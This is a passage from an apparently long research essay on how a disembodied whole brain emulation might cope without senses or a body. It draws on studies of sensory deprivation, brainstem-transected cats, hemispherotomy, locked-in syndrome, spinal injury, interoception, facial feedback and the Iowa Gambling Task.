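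Under the model, the senses should also seem too strong when input returns. With the gain at 1, the original input would make the neuron fire 10 times a second, twice its normal rate. Myers and colleagues report that soldiers leaving the cubicles found colours highly saturated and the world crowded with sounds. After a week of total darkness in otherwise normal surroundings, volunteers in Manitoba became more sensitive to touch, pain, sounds and smells, and most of these changes were still measurable days later. These findings don't prove that synapses had changed, since anyone might find colours striking after four days in the dark.

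Charles Bonnet syndrome is the best clinical example of how an adult brain responds to losing input. People who have lost much of their sight, often from retinal disease, see patterns, faces, or small figures in elaborate costumes, although their minds are otherwise sound. In the 1990s Robert Teunisse and colleagues found the syndrome in 60 of 505 patients with poor eyesight. Most people with it know, or quickly learn, that the images are not real. In 1998 Dominic ffytche and colleagues scanned patients' brains as they hallucinated and found activity in the regions that normally process the features they were seeing, such as the colour area when the images were in colour.

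So a brain can produce false images and still support ordinary conversation, planning and judgement. But these patients have lost only one sense, so they can reach out to touch a figure or ask someone else whether it is there. An emulation with no senses would have no such check, and might find it harder to tell its own images from the world.

Homeostatic plasticity is too slow to explain everything that deprived people see. It takes hours or days, yet Myers and colleagues found that control soldiers who spent only a short time in complete darkness reported visual sensations as often, and as vividly, as men who had been isolated for days. A faster process must also act early on. Perhaps weak internal images are always present and become noticeable once stronger signals from the eyes no longer mask them. If an emulation's makers copied the neurons accurately, it would reproduce both the fast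 and the slow processes, so they should expect it to see things in the dark as the original person would have.

### Cutting the brain off from the body

Volunteers in a dark room still feel the bed, their breathing and their full bladders. In the 1930s the Belgian physiologist Frédéric Bremer removed much more input from cats' brains by cutting through the brainstem, the stalk that joins the brain to the spinal cord. When he cut at the top of the spinal cord (the *encéphale isolé*, or isolated head-brain), brain activity still alternated between waking and sleeping patterns. The brain showed only the slow waves of sleep after a higher cut through the midbrain (the *cerveau isolé*, or isolated forebrain).

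Bremer thought the forebrain slept because it had lost most of its sensory input. The higher cut left only sight and smell, whereas the lower one also spared hearing, balance and feeling in the face. But the higher cut also separated the forebrain from the core of the brainstem, and in 1949 Giuseppe Moruzzi and Horace Magoun showed that stimulating this core could switch a cat's brain from slow waves to a waking pattern. Donald Lindsley's group then tested the two explanations separately. Cats still showed waking activity after the group cut their sensory pathways in the midbrain, but cats with damage to the core and intact sensory pathways did not.

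A brainstem cut between the two that Bremer made comes closest to an emulation without input. In the late 1950s, a group in Pisa cut cats' brainstems halfway down the pons, just above the point where the nerves that carry feeling from the face enter. This left only sight and smell, but the brain showed waking activity most of the time, even after the researchers removed those two senses as well. A brain that keeps the upper part of its brainstem can apparently wake itself up with almost no nerve signals from outside.

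Bremer's sleeping forebrain has a human counterpart in patients who have had a hemispherotomy. In this operation, surgeons treat severe epilepsy by cutting all the connections between the diseased part of the cortex and the rest of the brain, leaving the disconnected tissue in the skull with its blood supply. *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) compared recordings from ten awake children before and after the surgery, which disconnected an entire hemisphere in seven of them and a large part of one in the other three.

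Colombo and colleagues measured how the strength of the brain's electrical activity falls as frequency rises. Roughly, the power P at frequency f follows

P(f) = C × f^k

where C is a constant and k is a negative number called the spectral exponent. If k is −1, activity at 1 cycle per second has 10 times the power of activity at 10 cycles per second. If k is −2, it has 100 times the power. The exponent falls in deep sleep and under many anaesthetics, and researchers have validated it as a marker of consciousness even in people who are awake but almost completely paralysed.

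After surgery, the connected side of the children's brains had values typical of waking, while the disconnected side had values typical of deep sleep, along with large waves slower than two cycles per second. The disconnected side could stay this way for years. While the children rested quietly, some of the younger ones watching cartoons, one part of the cortex was awake and another was apparently in something like dreamless sleep.

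In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) studied blood flow in people who had had the operation and reached a more open conclusion. Of the 26 people studied, eight had enough undamaged tissue in the isolated hemisphere to analyse. In those eight, the hemisphere still showed the coordinated activity of the default-mode network, a set of regions that become more active when people daydream or remember, though the normal opposition between this network and other regions was weaker. Bauer and colleagues regard the network as necessary for consciousness but not as proof of it. Similar coordination can survive in coma, deep sleep and general anaesthesia, so the electrical recordings are a better guide to whether the tissue is awake.

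Neither study shows what would happen to a whole brain emulation without a body. The surgeons cut the cortex off from the thalamus, which relays most signals to it, and from the brainstem, which wakes it. A whole brain emulation would include both. Without sensory input, it would be more like the Pisa cats than the children's disconnected cortex, so it would probably alternate between waking and sleep instead of staying in slow waves. An emulation of only the cortex would probably stay in slow waves unless its makers replaced the missing signals from the thalamus and brainstem.

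The comparison with the cats is limited because their brains still received oxygen, sugar and hormones through the blood. A waking pattern of electrical activity is also not the same as a working mind, and nobody could find out whether the cats were confused or frightened.

### Loneliness is a separate problem

*Sensory Deprivation*, an early review in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, groups laboratory volunteers with explorers and prisoners. It reports that people in all these groups craved stimulation and movement, became suggestible, and had disorganised thinking and low mood, with hallucinations and delusions in extreme cases. But most laboratory volunteers had lost sensation, company and freedom, while a prisoner in a lit, noisy cell has mainly lost company and freedom.

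In 1969 Zubek's group tried to separate the effects of confinement, isolation from other people and sensory restriction. One group of volunteers spent a week confined to a small room with pictures, books, radio, television and visitors. Another had the same room without visitors, and with recorded music and hundreds of slides instead of radio and television. The researchers compared both groups with free-living volunteers and with people who had spent a week in diffuse light and noise. Confinement alone produced about half of the slowing of the alpha rhythm, and isolation from other people added nothing. The losses in thinking came almost entirely from sensory restriction. Many of the odd experiences, such as vivid memories, restlessness, changes in self-image and hallucination-like images, also occurred in people who were only confined, though less often.

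A week may be too short to show what loneliness does. In 2014 Fatos Kaba and colleagues reported on almost a quarter of a million admissions to New York City jails. About 7 per cent of the admissions included time in solitary confinement, but that group accounted for more than half of all acts of self-harm. Even after the researchers adjusted for serious mental illness, age and other factors, these prisoners were nearly seven times as likely as others to harm themselves. Part of the difference may arise because prisoners already at higher risk are sent to solitary, or because some hurt themselves to get out of it. Maureen O'Keefe and colleagues followed prisoners in Colorado for a year and found that, on average, those in solitary did not deteriorate more than the comparison groups. The danger seems to vary a great deal between people and prisons.

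An emulation that could only exchange text would have people to talk to but little to see or feel, the reverse of a prisoner in solitary. The Manitoba results suggest that conversation would not be enough to protect its thinking, though it might reduce stress. Soviet researchers cited by Zubek isolated people one at a time in a pressure chamber for 15 days and found higher levels of certain steroid products in their urine only when they had no communication with the experimenters. This is thin evidence, and everyone in these studies still had a body.

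### Zero, constant and random input are different conditions

A programmer could implement "no input" by setting I in the state equation to zero, holding it at a constant value or filling it with random noise.

Setting every nerve signal to zero is more drastic than putting someone in a dark room, because cells in the retina keep sending signals in complete darkness. The nerves from the balance organs also fire steadily when the head is still, then speed up or slow down when it turns. A person feels violent spinning if one of these nerves stops firing, but unsteadiness if both do. Nerves from the main arteries fire less when blood pressure drops, so if they stopped firing, the brainstem would send commands to speed up the heart and narrow the blood vessels, as it does when blood pressure falls. Setting the chemical inputs to zero would be worse, since a blood sugar level of zero would mean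 coma and death in a living person.

Holding each nerve at its usual resting rate would avoid these false alarms. The balance nerves would indicate a still head and the arteries a normal blood pressure. But nothing would change when the emulated person tried to look around or lift an arm, so they would seem paralysed. They might also soon stop seeing anything. In experiments, an image held perfectly still on the retina fades from view within seconds.

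Random noise is closest to the McGill method, which used blank light and a steady hum. In the simple model of gain, random noise or constant input with the same average strength as normal input would keep a neuron's average firing rate at 5. Only zero input would make the gain rise. If rising gain were the main cause of harm, darkness and silence should have been worse for the volunteers than light and noise. But in Manitoba, a week of light and noise slowed the alpha rhythm by 1.21 cycles per second, while a week of darkness and silence slowed it by 0.85. Meaningless input may therefore be harder on a brain than very little input, for reasons the model leaves out.

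No volunteer has received random signals on every nerve, so the deprivation experiments don't show how a person would cope with them. Random signals in the optic nerve might look like fog or static. Random signals from the muscles would indicate arms and legs in impossible positions that change from moment to moment.

Programmers would also have options that the psychologists lacked. They could pause the emulation or return it to a saved state from before the deprivation began. They could also fix the strength of every synapse so that the gain could not rise, but the emulated person would then be unable to form lasting memories. Fixing the synapses would not prevent the early effects, because some volunteers saw lights or grew restless within the first few hours, long before their synapses could have changed much.

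## Do people who permanently lose bodily feeling or movement stay themselves?

The deprivation experiments lasted two weeks at most, but some injuries and illnesses permanently take away feeling or movement. Researchers have followed a few of these people for decades to learn what happened to their emotions, thinking and personality. Each condition removes different signals and leaves some important ones in place.

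| Condition | Mostly lost | Mostly kept |
|---|---|---|
| Locked-in syndrome | Speech and all voluntary movement, except usually blinking and looking up and down | Sight, hearing, much bodily feeling, blood chemistry |
| Complete spinal cord injury | Feeling and movement below the injury, and some control of the organs | Senses of the head, the vagus nerve, blood chemistry |
| Loss of large sensory nerve fibres | Touch and proprioception from the neck or face down | Movement, pain, temperature, balance |
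| Pure autonomic failure | Automatic changes in heart rate, blood pressure and sweating | Touch, proprioception, movement |
| Congenital insensitivity to pain | Pain, from birth | Usually touch, proprioception and movement |

The vagus nerve connects the brainstem with the heart, gut and other organs. It doesn't run through the spinal cord, so even a break high in the neck usually leaves it intact.

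### Locked-in syndrome

The usual cause of locked-in syndrome is a stroke in the front of the pons, where the pathways from the brain to the muscles run. The pathways that carry sensation lie further back, and many patients keep at least some feeling. In *French Survey on Pain Perception and Management in Patients with Locked-In Syndrome*, 49 per cent of 51 patients reported pain. These patients still get input from their bodies, but they can do very little to change it by moving.

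For *A survey on self-assessed well-being*, Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues (2011) wrote to 168 members of a French patients' association. They asked people to rate their lives from −5 (as bad as the worst period of their lives) to +5 (as good as the best period before they fell ill). Of the 65 who gave usable answers, 47 (72 per cent) chose 0 or higher, which the researchers counted as happy. The median rating was +3 in this group and −4 among the other 18.

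Those 65 people were only 39 per cent of the patients invited. Bruno and colleagues suspect that the unhappiest patients were the least likely to reply, and those who sent back incomplete forms were in more pain than the rest. If all 103 missing patients had been unhappy, 28 per cent of those invited would have been happy. Caregivers also helped to fill in the forms, which may have discouraged complaints. Seventy per cent of the 65 had regained some movement in their limbs, so many were less paralysed than the name of the condition suggests. Even among the happy patients, only half wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their hearts stopped.

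People who had been locked in for longer tended to be happier. They may have adapted, or the unhappiest may have died sooner. Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues sent 67 members of the same association a questionnaire twice, six years apart, for *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (2015). Of the 30 people who rated their lives both times, eleven gave a higher rating the second time, ten the same and nine a lower one. The researchers knew of only two deaths, but another 26 people did not reply. The typical patient had already been locked in for seven years at the start, so the study shows little about how people got through the first months.

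Patients who used a yes-no code, such as blinking, rated their lives lower than those who didn't, though the difference was no longer significant once Rousseau and colleagues adjusted for suicidal thoughts. *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome* (Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama, 2023) reviewed 13 studies and concluded that well-being was generally close to normal. The results for depression were mixed. Patients tended to look depressed on a questionnaire for the general public but normal on one for people with motor neurone disease, possibly because the general questionnaire counts some effects of paralysis as symptoms of depression.

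Someone can be content and still feel like a different person. In *From armchair to wheelchair*, Nizzi, Demertzi and colleagues (2012) asked 44 locked-in patients how far they agreed with 15 statements such as "I still am the same person". Total scores could range from −30 (a complete break in identity) to +30 (complete continuity). The patients averaged 3, while 20 healthy medical professionals who tried to imagine being locked in averaged −1. Most patients felt they were still themselves, but the average was low and the scores varied widely, so many must have felt some break with the past. Only about a third of the patients who received the questionnaire returned it, and nobody asked their relatives whether they had changed.

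Patients who accepted their changed bodies as their own were more likely to feel like the same person. Nizzi and colleagues concluded that what matters is how a person represents their body. *The body social*, which takes an enactivist view, objects that this explanation relies entirely on something inside the brain and makes the body itself seem trivial. Nizzi and colleagues' conclusion is encouraging for emulation, because the scan would copy the brain's representation of the body. But the patients still had bodies that they could see and often feel, and those signals may keep the representation intact.

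The early months can be much harder. *Cortical Brain Changes in Patients With Locked-In Syndrome Experiencing Hallucinations and Delusions* (Sarà, Cornia and colleagues, 2018) draws on the records of ten patients who could move only their eyes and eyelids. Five had hallucinated, and one of them also had delusions. The symptoms typically began a month after the injury and lasted four months. Most of the five saw people or objects moving around the room, or felt their motionless limbs move. All ten patients scored normally on a reasoning test. The symptoms cleared up without drugs in four of the five, and they tended to improve when staff kept explaining that the perceptions were not real.

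The stroke itself may have caused these hallucinations, since brainstem damage can do that. An emulation of a healthy brain would not have this damage. But a brain that sends movement commands and never gets the usual response might well produce false sensations of movement, and a poor body simulator could fail to give an emulation that response.

Longer paralysis may also change the brain. In *Disembodied Mind*, Pistoia, Cornia and colleagues (2016) compared scans of 11 locked-in patients, taken about nine months after their injuries, with scans of 44 healthy people. The patients had less tissue in several parts of the cortex, including areas involved in planning movement and in emotion. This doesn't prove that their brains had shrunk, because the study didn't compare them with earlier scans of the same patients. Other experiments found that locked-in patients were poor at mentally rotating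 pictures of hands but could still rotate geometric shapes. An emulation that could never move might lose the same skill, if its synapses changed as a living brain's do.

People who lose even their eye movements usually can't tell anyone how they are. In 2022 Ujwal Chaudhary and colleagues described an exception, a man with motor neurone disease who had electrodes in his motor cortex. He learned to select letters by changing how fast nearby neurons fired, guided by a tone that rose and fell with the firing. He asked for a head massage, curry, and an album by the band Tool, played loudly. He also spelled out that he loved his son. He clearly still had a personality of his own, but by then the implant had again given him a way to act and sense the result.

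### Moving a body one cannot feel

After a viral infection at 19, Ian Waterman lost touch and proprioception (the sense of where his limbs are) from the neck down. The nerves to his muscles still worked, but at first he could not make any controlled movement. He taught himself to walk by watching his body and planning each step. *Motor output variability, deafferentation, and putative deficits in kinesthetic reafference* reports that he has to think about every action, even sitting, and that a head cold can send him to bed because he can't concentrate well enough to move.

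At 31, a woman known in research papers as GL lost the same kinds of feeling from about the mouth down. According to *Proprioceptive loss and the perception, control and learning of arm movements*, she never walked unaided again and gave up trying because it was so demanding.

Neither patient seems to have become a different person. Waterman went back to work, and the neurologist Jonathan Cole, who has known him since the 1980s, wrote a biography that portrays him as stubborn rather than damaged. David McNeill, Cole and colleagues found that Waterman still gestures in time with his speech when he can't see his hands. But nobody had tested either patient's personality before the illness, so this evidence comes mostly from interviews and biography.

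Their thinking is mostly normal too, with some differences in how they handle space. In *Does Proprioception Influence Human Spatial Cognition?*, GL and Waterman listened to descriptions of places and then compared the distances between landmarks. Both took longer on average than healthy people of about their age. GL made more errors than the healthy group and Waterman made fewer, so losing proprioception cannot be the only thing that affected accuracy.

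In *Somatosensory Loss Influences the Adoption of Self-Centered Versus Decentered Perspectives*, researchers traced letters such as "b" and "d" on people's heads. People read the same strokes as one letter if they imagine seeing them from inside the head and as the other if they imagine seeing them from outside. Turning the head relative to the body affected which viewpoint healthy people chose, but not which viewpoint GL and Waterman chose.

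An emulation without proprioception might therefore remain recognisable as the same person but behave quite differently in everyday life. If every movement took conscious effort, the emulated person would have less attention left for conversation and might avoid physical activity. Observers could easily mistake this for depression or loss of interest.

GL and Waterman still receive some signals from their bodies. In 2002 Håkan Olausson and colleagues stroked GL's forearm with a soft brush, and she reported a faint, pleasant pressure where she normally feels no touch. Thin, slow nerve fibres that her illness had spared carried the signal to the insula, a region of the cortex that also receives signals from the internal organs. So we can't tell from their emotional lives what would happen to someone who received no bodily signals.

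### Is emotion the perception of bodily change?

In 1884 the psychologist William James argued that bodily changes come before emotion. He thought that a frightening sight first makes the heart race and the muscles tense, and that fear consists in the brain sensing these changes. This reverses the common assumption that people tremble because they are afraid. James wrote, as quoted in *Understanding Emotions*, that "our feeling of the same changes as they occur is the emotion". The physician Carl Lange published a similar view a year later, and psychologists now call it the James–Lange theory.

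If the theory is right, people who can't sense their bodies should feel less emotion, and those who have lost the most feedback should feel the least. The theory does not predict that locked-in patients will be unemotional, because they can still feel their hearts pounding. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* points out that the theory also doesn't explain why some events make us run away and others do not. The brain has to recognise a bear as dangerous before the body reacts, and an emulation could presumably do that without a body.

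The physiologist Walter Cannon tested James's theory in the 1920s by removing cats' sympathetic nerves, which speed up the heart and make the fur stand on end. The cats still behaved angrily when a dog barked at them. But James's theory is about feelings, and Cannon couldn't tell from the cats' behavior whether their rage felt the same as before.

James had already looked for a human test of the theory. The German doctor Adolf Strümpell described a shoemaker's apprentice of about 15 who had no feeling anywhere in his body and could see with only one eye and hear with only one ear. The boy showed shame when he soiled his bed, and grief when he saw a favourite dish that he could no longer taste. James replied that the boy might have been behaving emotionally with "a quite cold heart". If so, the case doesn't refute the theory, but losing the feelings need not change the behaviour.

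Researchers have studied more patients with spinal injuries, though their loss is less clear-cut. Hohmann (1966) interviewed 26 men for *Some Effects of Spinal Cord Lesions on Experienced Emotional Feelings*, asking them to compare their emotions before and after injury. They reported less anger, fear and sexual excitement, and more sentimentality. The reductions were generally larger in men injured higher on the spinal cord, as the James–Lange theory predicts. One man said he still yelled when he saw an injustice, but that it was "a mental kind of anger".

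The men had to remember how they had felt years earlier. Hohmann was also paraplegic and knew all of them well, which may have made them more frank or influenced their answers. The study had no comparison group to show how much of the change came from age or from life in a wheelchair.

In 1988 Kathleen Chwalisz, Ed Diener and Dennis Gallagher added such comparisons, including one with people with other disabilities. People with spinal injuries still reported strong emotions, and some felt certain emotions more strongly than before their injuries. Chwalisz and colleagues concluded that sensing bodily arousal is not necessary for emotion, though it may make emotion more intense. Patients in the Netherlands later said they had become more emotionally excitable overall, nearly the opposite of what Hohmann's patients had reported.

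More recent experiments have found limited changes. In *Emotional and autonomic consequences of spinal cord injury* (2006), Nicotra, Critchley and colleagues taught people that one picture of a face might come with a painful shock to the arm. Compared with healthy people, patients with spinal injuries had stronger responses to the threat in some brain regions and weaker responses in others. *Contribution of Interoceptive Information to Emotional Processing* (Lucci, Sablone and Nista, 2016) discusses an experiment in which people with complete spinal injuries had difficulty rating their own reactions to frightening and angry scenes, but recognised emotions in faces normally.

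Pistoia, Conson and colleagues (2010) found that locked-in patients, who cannot move their faces at will, were worse than healthy people at recognising negative expressions but reacted normally to emotional scenes (*Impaired Conscious Recognition of Negative Facial Expressions in Patients with Locked-in Syndrome*). They took this to mean that people recognise an expression partly by imitating it. But in *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation*, Vannuscorps, Andres and Caramazza tested 11 people born with facial paralysis, and two of them did as well as people without it in all five of the main experiments. Those two results show that a brain can learn to recognise expressions without moving a face, though an adult who loses the ability to move their face might still be worse at it for a while.

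Spinal injury can also weaken the feeling of having a body. *The Sense of the Body in Individuals with Spinal Cord Injury* (Lenggenhager, Pazzaglia and colleagues, 2012) compared 30 patients with 16 healthy people on a questionnaire about depersonalisation, the sense of being detached from oneself or one's surroundings. The patients averaged 41.1 and the healthy people 22.8, both below the score of about 70 that suggests a clinical disorder. The groups differed clearly on only three of the 28 items, including "Parts of my body feel as if they don't belong to me" and one about losing sensations such as hunger and thirst. People who have lost feeling in half their bodies could agree with both without being detached from reality, so the gap in scores probably overstates the psychological change.

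### A heart that never races

Pure autonomic failure is a better test of whether emotion depends on bodily arousal. The disease usually begins in middle age or later and destroys nerves that automatically adjust the heart, blood vessels and sweat glands. Patients can still feel touch and move normally, and their brains can still sense the body. But fear no longer makes the heart race or the palms sweat, so the brain has much less bodily change to detect.

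In 2001 Hugo Critchley, Christopher Mathias and Raymond Dolan scanned patients with this disease during mental and physical effort. The patients' activity in the brainstem and the cingulate cortex, a region that helps control bodily arousal, differed from healthy people's, and their emotional responses were subtly impaired. Critchley's group later tested how well such patients recognised emotions, understood other people and made risky decisions, and concluded in 2004 that social behaviour and motivation do not critically depend on feedback from automatic bodily responses.

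An emulation would be in a similar position if its body simulator kept the heart rate steady whatever happened. Going by these patients, the emulated person's emotions might be slightly flatter, but their judgement and manners would probably stay intact.

James's theory looks too strong in its original form, since people can lose much of their bodily feedback and still have emotions. But none of these patients had lost all of it. Antonio Damasio, who revived the theory, also proposed that the brain can imitate a bodily change internally. An emulation would include the circuits that do this, but nobody knows how long they would keep working properly without signals from a body to correct them.

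### Living without pain

Leaving pain out of a simulated body could be risky, though a designer might want to do it. People with congenital insensitivity to pain burn themselves, bite their tongues and walk on broken bones. In 2006 geneticists described a boy in Pakistan who walked on hot coals and put knives through his arms as a street performer. He died at about 14 after jumping off a roof. A simulated body need not suffer lasting damage, but a person who got used to a painless one might become careless in a robot body.

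People who have never felt pain can still care about the pain of others. *Walking a fine line* describes brain scans by Nicolas Danziger and colleagues in which pictures of people in pain activated the insula and part of the cingulate cortex, whether or not the viewer had ever felt pain. Those who had never felt it used additional areas at the front of the brain, so they may have worked out what others felt by reasoning.

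However, they had a lifetime to learn this, while an emulated adult would lose pain suddenly. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* may be a closer comparison, because it used hypnosis to lower ordinary adults' sensitivity to pain. Their brains then responded less to other people's pain, but the effect was temporary and does not show that they became less kind.

### Could someone lose all of it?

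People cope with one loss by relying on what is left. Waterman watches his limbs because he cannot feel them. A locked-in patient can listen to music and feel someone's hand. Someone with a broken neck still has a face that can feel, a vagus nerve, and hormones in the blood. A disembodied emulation with only a text channel would have none of these to rely on. So even if people can stay themselves without movement, touch, a racing heart or pain, these cases do not show that an emulation could do without all four.

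An emulation would also lack the company of people who can see and touch it. Drawing on locked-in patients' own accounts, Nizzi, Blandin and Demertzi argue that these patients regain their standing as persons as more of the people around them recognise it. Most of the patients Bruno and colleagues surveyed lived at home, and most had a partner. An emulation could have devoted friends, but they might find it harder to treat lines of text as the person they knew.

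An emulation could be better off than the patients in other ways. It would have no brain damage, bedsores or fear of suffocating, and would not need a nurse to turn it over. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* links changes in empathy after spinal injury partly to long-lasting pain, which a programmer could switch off. Some of the unhappiness in the surveys may come from problems like these rather than from the missing signals.

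The evidence reasonably supports using a body simulator with crude touch, no pain or weak muscle feedback, provided that the emulated person can see, hear, act and talk to people, and the simulated blood is normal. That person would probably keep their character, though they might move badly and need months to adjust. These patients offer very little reassurance about an emulation with no bodily signals at all.

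The apprentice Strümpell studied may be the closest anyone has come to having no sensory input. The boy fell asleep within a few minutes when Strümpell covered his good eye and blocked his good ear. Doctors at the time could not rule out a psychological cause for his numbness, and the same cause might explain the sleep, since the Pisa cats stayed awake most of the time with even less input.

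## How much do the heart, gut, hormones and immune system shape mood and judgement?

Even locked-in patients keep their hormones and many signals from their internal organs, but an emulation would have neither unless engineers supplied them. Experimenters can't remove all of these signals from a healthy person, but they have altered them one at a time, for instance by speeding up the hearts of mice or causing inflammation in volunteers for a few hours.

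### Nerves and blood

Organs affect the brain through nerves and through the blood. The vagus nerve carries signals to the nucleus of the solitary tract, a group of cells low in the brainstem. Other fibres run through the spinal cord, which also carries pain, temperature and gentle touch from the skin. Both pathways continue to the thalamus, the amygdala and the insula, as *Neurophysiological dynamics of visceral signals in emotion, self and bodily consciousness* describes. *Development of interoception* identifies the insula as the main cortical area for interoception, the brain's sensing of the body's internal state.

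Most blood vessels in the brain keep out many substances, but some hormones, including cortisol and insulin, pass through the vessel walls and act on receptors inside the brain. Other hormones act at the circumventricular organs, small areas where the vessel walls are leaky. *The physiology of interoception and its adaptive role in consciousness* counts these areas as part of the interoceptive system, along with the vagus nerve and the spinal cord.

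Nerve signals and chemical signals from the body can reach the same neurons. *Paraventricular thalamic neurons respond to vagus nerve activation and modulate anxious behavior* (2026) reports that one part of the thalamus responded both to the left vagus nerve and to signals that did not depend on that nerve, including chemical ones. No other region the researchers examined did both. If an emulation had lifelike nerve signals but unchanging blood chemistry, this region would receive combinations of signals that it never received in the original brain.

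A programmer could feed nerve signals into the cut end of each simulated nerve. Hormones are harder to simulate, because they act wherever neurons have the right receptors, and they often change how a neuron responds to other signals instead of making it fire. So the brain emulator has to include the receptors, and the body simulator has to supply a level for each hormone.

### Regulating the body in advance

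The brain often adjusts the body before a need arises, which physiologists call allostasis. Cortisol starts to rise at two or three in the morning and peaks when a person wakes, according to *Cognitive Assessment in Adults With Adrenal Cortisol Insufficiency*, so the body is ready for activity before the day begins. The first taste of food also triggers the release of a little insulin before any sugar from the food reaches the blood.

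*An interoceptive model of energy allostasis linking metabolic and mental health* (Mehrhof, Fleming and Nord, 2025) proposes that the brain uses internal signals to predict how much energy the body will have and need, and that depression can follow when this process goes wrong. The model might help explain why about one in four people with type 2 diabetes has depression, twice the usual rate. It is a framework for research, and most of it still needs testing.

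A toy model gives an idea of what might happen to an emulated person whose simulated heart never sped up. Let p be the rise in heart rate that the brain expects during exertion, s the rise it senses, and a the fraction of the error it corrects each time:

new p = p + a × (s − p)

Suppose the brain expects 30 extra heartbeats a minute during effort, senses none, and corrects a tenth of the remaining error each time. Its expectation falls to 27 after one attempt and to about 10 after ten. At first the mismatch would be large and might feel like weakness or illness. It would shrink as the brain adapted, but if engineers later installed a better heart, the brain's expectations would be wrong again. The mismatch is probably tolerable, since people with pure autonomic failure have similar hearts and their emotions change only slightly.

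### Speeding up the heart

Anxiety makes the heart beat faster. It is harder to test whether a fast heart causes anxiety, because the drugs that speed it up also act elsewhere in the body. Hsueh, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Cardiogenic control of affective behavioural state*, avoided this problem with a light-controlled pacemaker. They used a virus to add a light-sensitive protein to the heart muscle of mice and dressed the mice in vests with a small lamp over the chest. Each flash passed through the skin and triggered a heartbeat. The lamp drove the heart at 900 beats a minute for half a second, then paused for a second and a half. Control mice wore the same vests and got the same flashes, but their hearts lacked the protein.

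The mice did not seem to dislike the fast rhythm itself. When the lamp came on in only one half of a box, the 16 paced mice spent as much time in that half as the 16 controls did. But in a raised maze with two walled arms and two exposed ones, the paced mice spent less time in the exposed arms than the controls did.

The researchers also trained thirsty mice to press a lever for water. Pacing made no difference until one press in ten brought a mild shock instead of a drink. Eight control mice then kept pressing about as often as before, while eight paced mice pressed less often, and three of the paced mice gave up before the end.

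The insula seems to be necessary for this effect. Its neurons became more active during pacing, and when Hsueh and colleagues silenced them, all six paced mice finished the session that included shocks, compared with only one of six when the insula was working normally. Silencing part of the prefrontal cortex did not help.

A simulated heart that raced for no reason could make an emulated person overcautious, though perhaps only in situations that called for some caution. Pacing mouse hearts irregularly at a normal average rate of 660 beats a minute did not make the animals anxious. This suggests that a body simulator could get the timing of individual heartbeats wrong without doing much harm. However, the experiment added a false signal without removing the true one, so it provides little evidence about an emulation with no heartbeat.

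The brain produces a small electrical response to each heartbeat. *Heartbeat-evoked potentials reveal interoceptive dysfunction in clinical disorders* (2026) reviews studies of this response, which differs between healthy people and patients with several psychiatric disorders. In some studies, it was larger in people with worse anxiety. These are correlations, so we can't tell whether an abnormal response makes people ill.

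People also interpret what they feel. Someone who notices a pounding heart may blame the stairs or fear a heart attack. In *Making sense of sensation*, Savage, Felsenheimer and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers have paid too little attention to the role of such interpretations in mental health. An emulated person could also suspect a software fault, and might then worry about a normal heart flutter or ignore their own fear because they assumed the simulator had caused it.

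### Does smiling make people happier?

In 1988 Fritz Strack and colleagues asked people to rate cartoons while holding a pen in their mouths. People who held it between their teeth, which produces something like a smile, found the cartoons funnier than people who held it between their lips. Seventeen research teams later repeated the experiment with 1,894 people and found almost no difference, as *Kinds of Replication* recounts.

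Supporters and critics of the idea then designed a new test together. In *A multi-lab test of the facial feedback hypothesis*, Coles, March and colleagues (2022) recruited 3,878 people in 19 countries. Some copied a photograph of a smiling actor, some followed instructions to move particular facial muscles, and some held a pen in their teeth. Everyone also made a neutral face and rated their happiness from 1 to 7 after each pose. The main analysis covered only the 1,504 people who did the task properly and showed no sign of guessing its purpose.

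Copying a smile raised happiness by 0.49 of a point and moving the muscles raised it by 0.40. The pen raised it by 0.04, which could easily be chance. For comparison, looking at pleasant photographs raised it by 0.30. *Facial feedback on the perception and memory for emotional faces* (2026) found that the pen did affect how positively people rated happy faces, but not neutral or angry ones.

Strack's group had used the pen so that people would not realise they were smiling. The pen method failed in the larger study, which may mean that people in the other two groups noticed their smiles and inferred that they must be happy. Coles and colleagues consider this explanation but also point out that biting a pen may not produce a good smile. Either way, an emulated person with a stiff simulated face would probably lose only a little cheerfulness. Many locked-in patients report being happy, although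 most of them cannot smile at will.

### Gut feelings and gambling

Damasio's somatic marker hypothesis gives the body a larger role in judgement. He proposed it to explain why patients with damage low in the middle of the frontal lobes make disastrous decisions about money and relationships despite doing well on intelligence tests. Damasio suggested that people learn to associate a type of choice with the bodily reaction its results produced. When they face a similar choice, part of that reaction returns, perhaps as a tightening in the stomach, and steers them away.

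In 1994 Antoine Bechara, Damasio and colleagues published a test of such decisions, now called the Iowa Gambling Task. Players get $2,000 in play money and draw 100 cards from four decks. In two of the decks each card pays $100, but every ten cards bring penalties of $1,250, for a net loss of $250. In the other two each card pays $50, and every ten cards bring penalties of $250, for a net gain of $250. Most healthy players gradually move to the $50 decks, while the patients keep drawing from the $100 decks.

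In 1997 Bechara's group measured how much players' hands sweated. Healthy players began to sweat slightly more before drawing from a bad deck, and began to avoid the bad decks before they could explain what was wrong with them. The patients did not sweat in anticipation. The researchers concluded that unconscious signals had guided the healthy players before they understood the game.

Tiago Maia and James McClelland objected in 2004 that researchers in the earlier study had asked players only broad questions about what they knew and felt. They ran the task again with much more specific questions, such as how good each deck was and how much a player expected to win or lose from it. Players who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better. If they already knew that, no unconscious bodily signal was needed to explain their choices.

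Bechara, Damasio and colleagues replied in 2005 that somatic markers do not have to be unconscious, and that knowing the right answer is not enough. Some of their patients had worked out which decks were bad and kept drawing from them. This is a fair defence, since Maia and McClelland had shown that people know which decks are better but had not shown that this knowledge alone produces good choices. But it leaves open whether the patients lacked a bodily signal or something else.

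The patients may have been slow to change their minds. The bad decks pay well at first, so players have to unlearn an early preference. In 2005 Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah rearranged the cards so that the losses came sooner, and patients with the same kind of brain damage did as well as healthy people. Nigel North and Ronan O'Carroll had also found that people with spinal cord damage in the neck did as well as others on the task, though their vagus nerves still worked.

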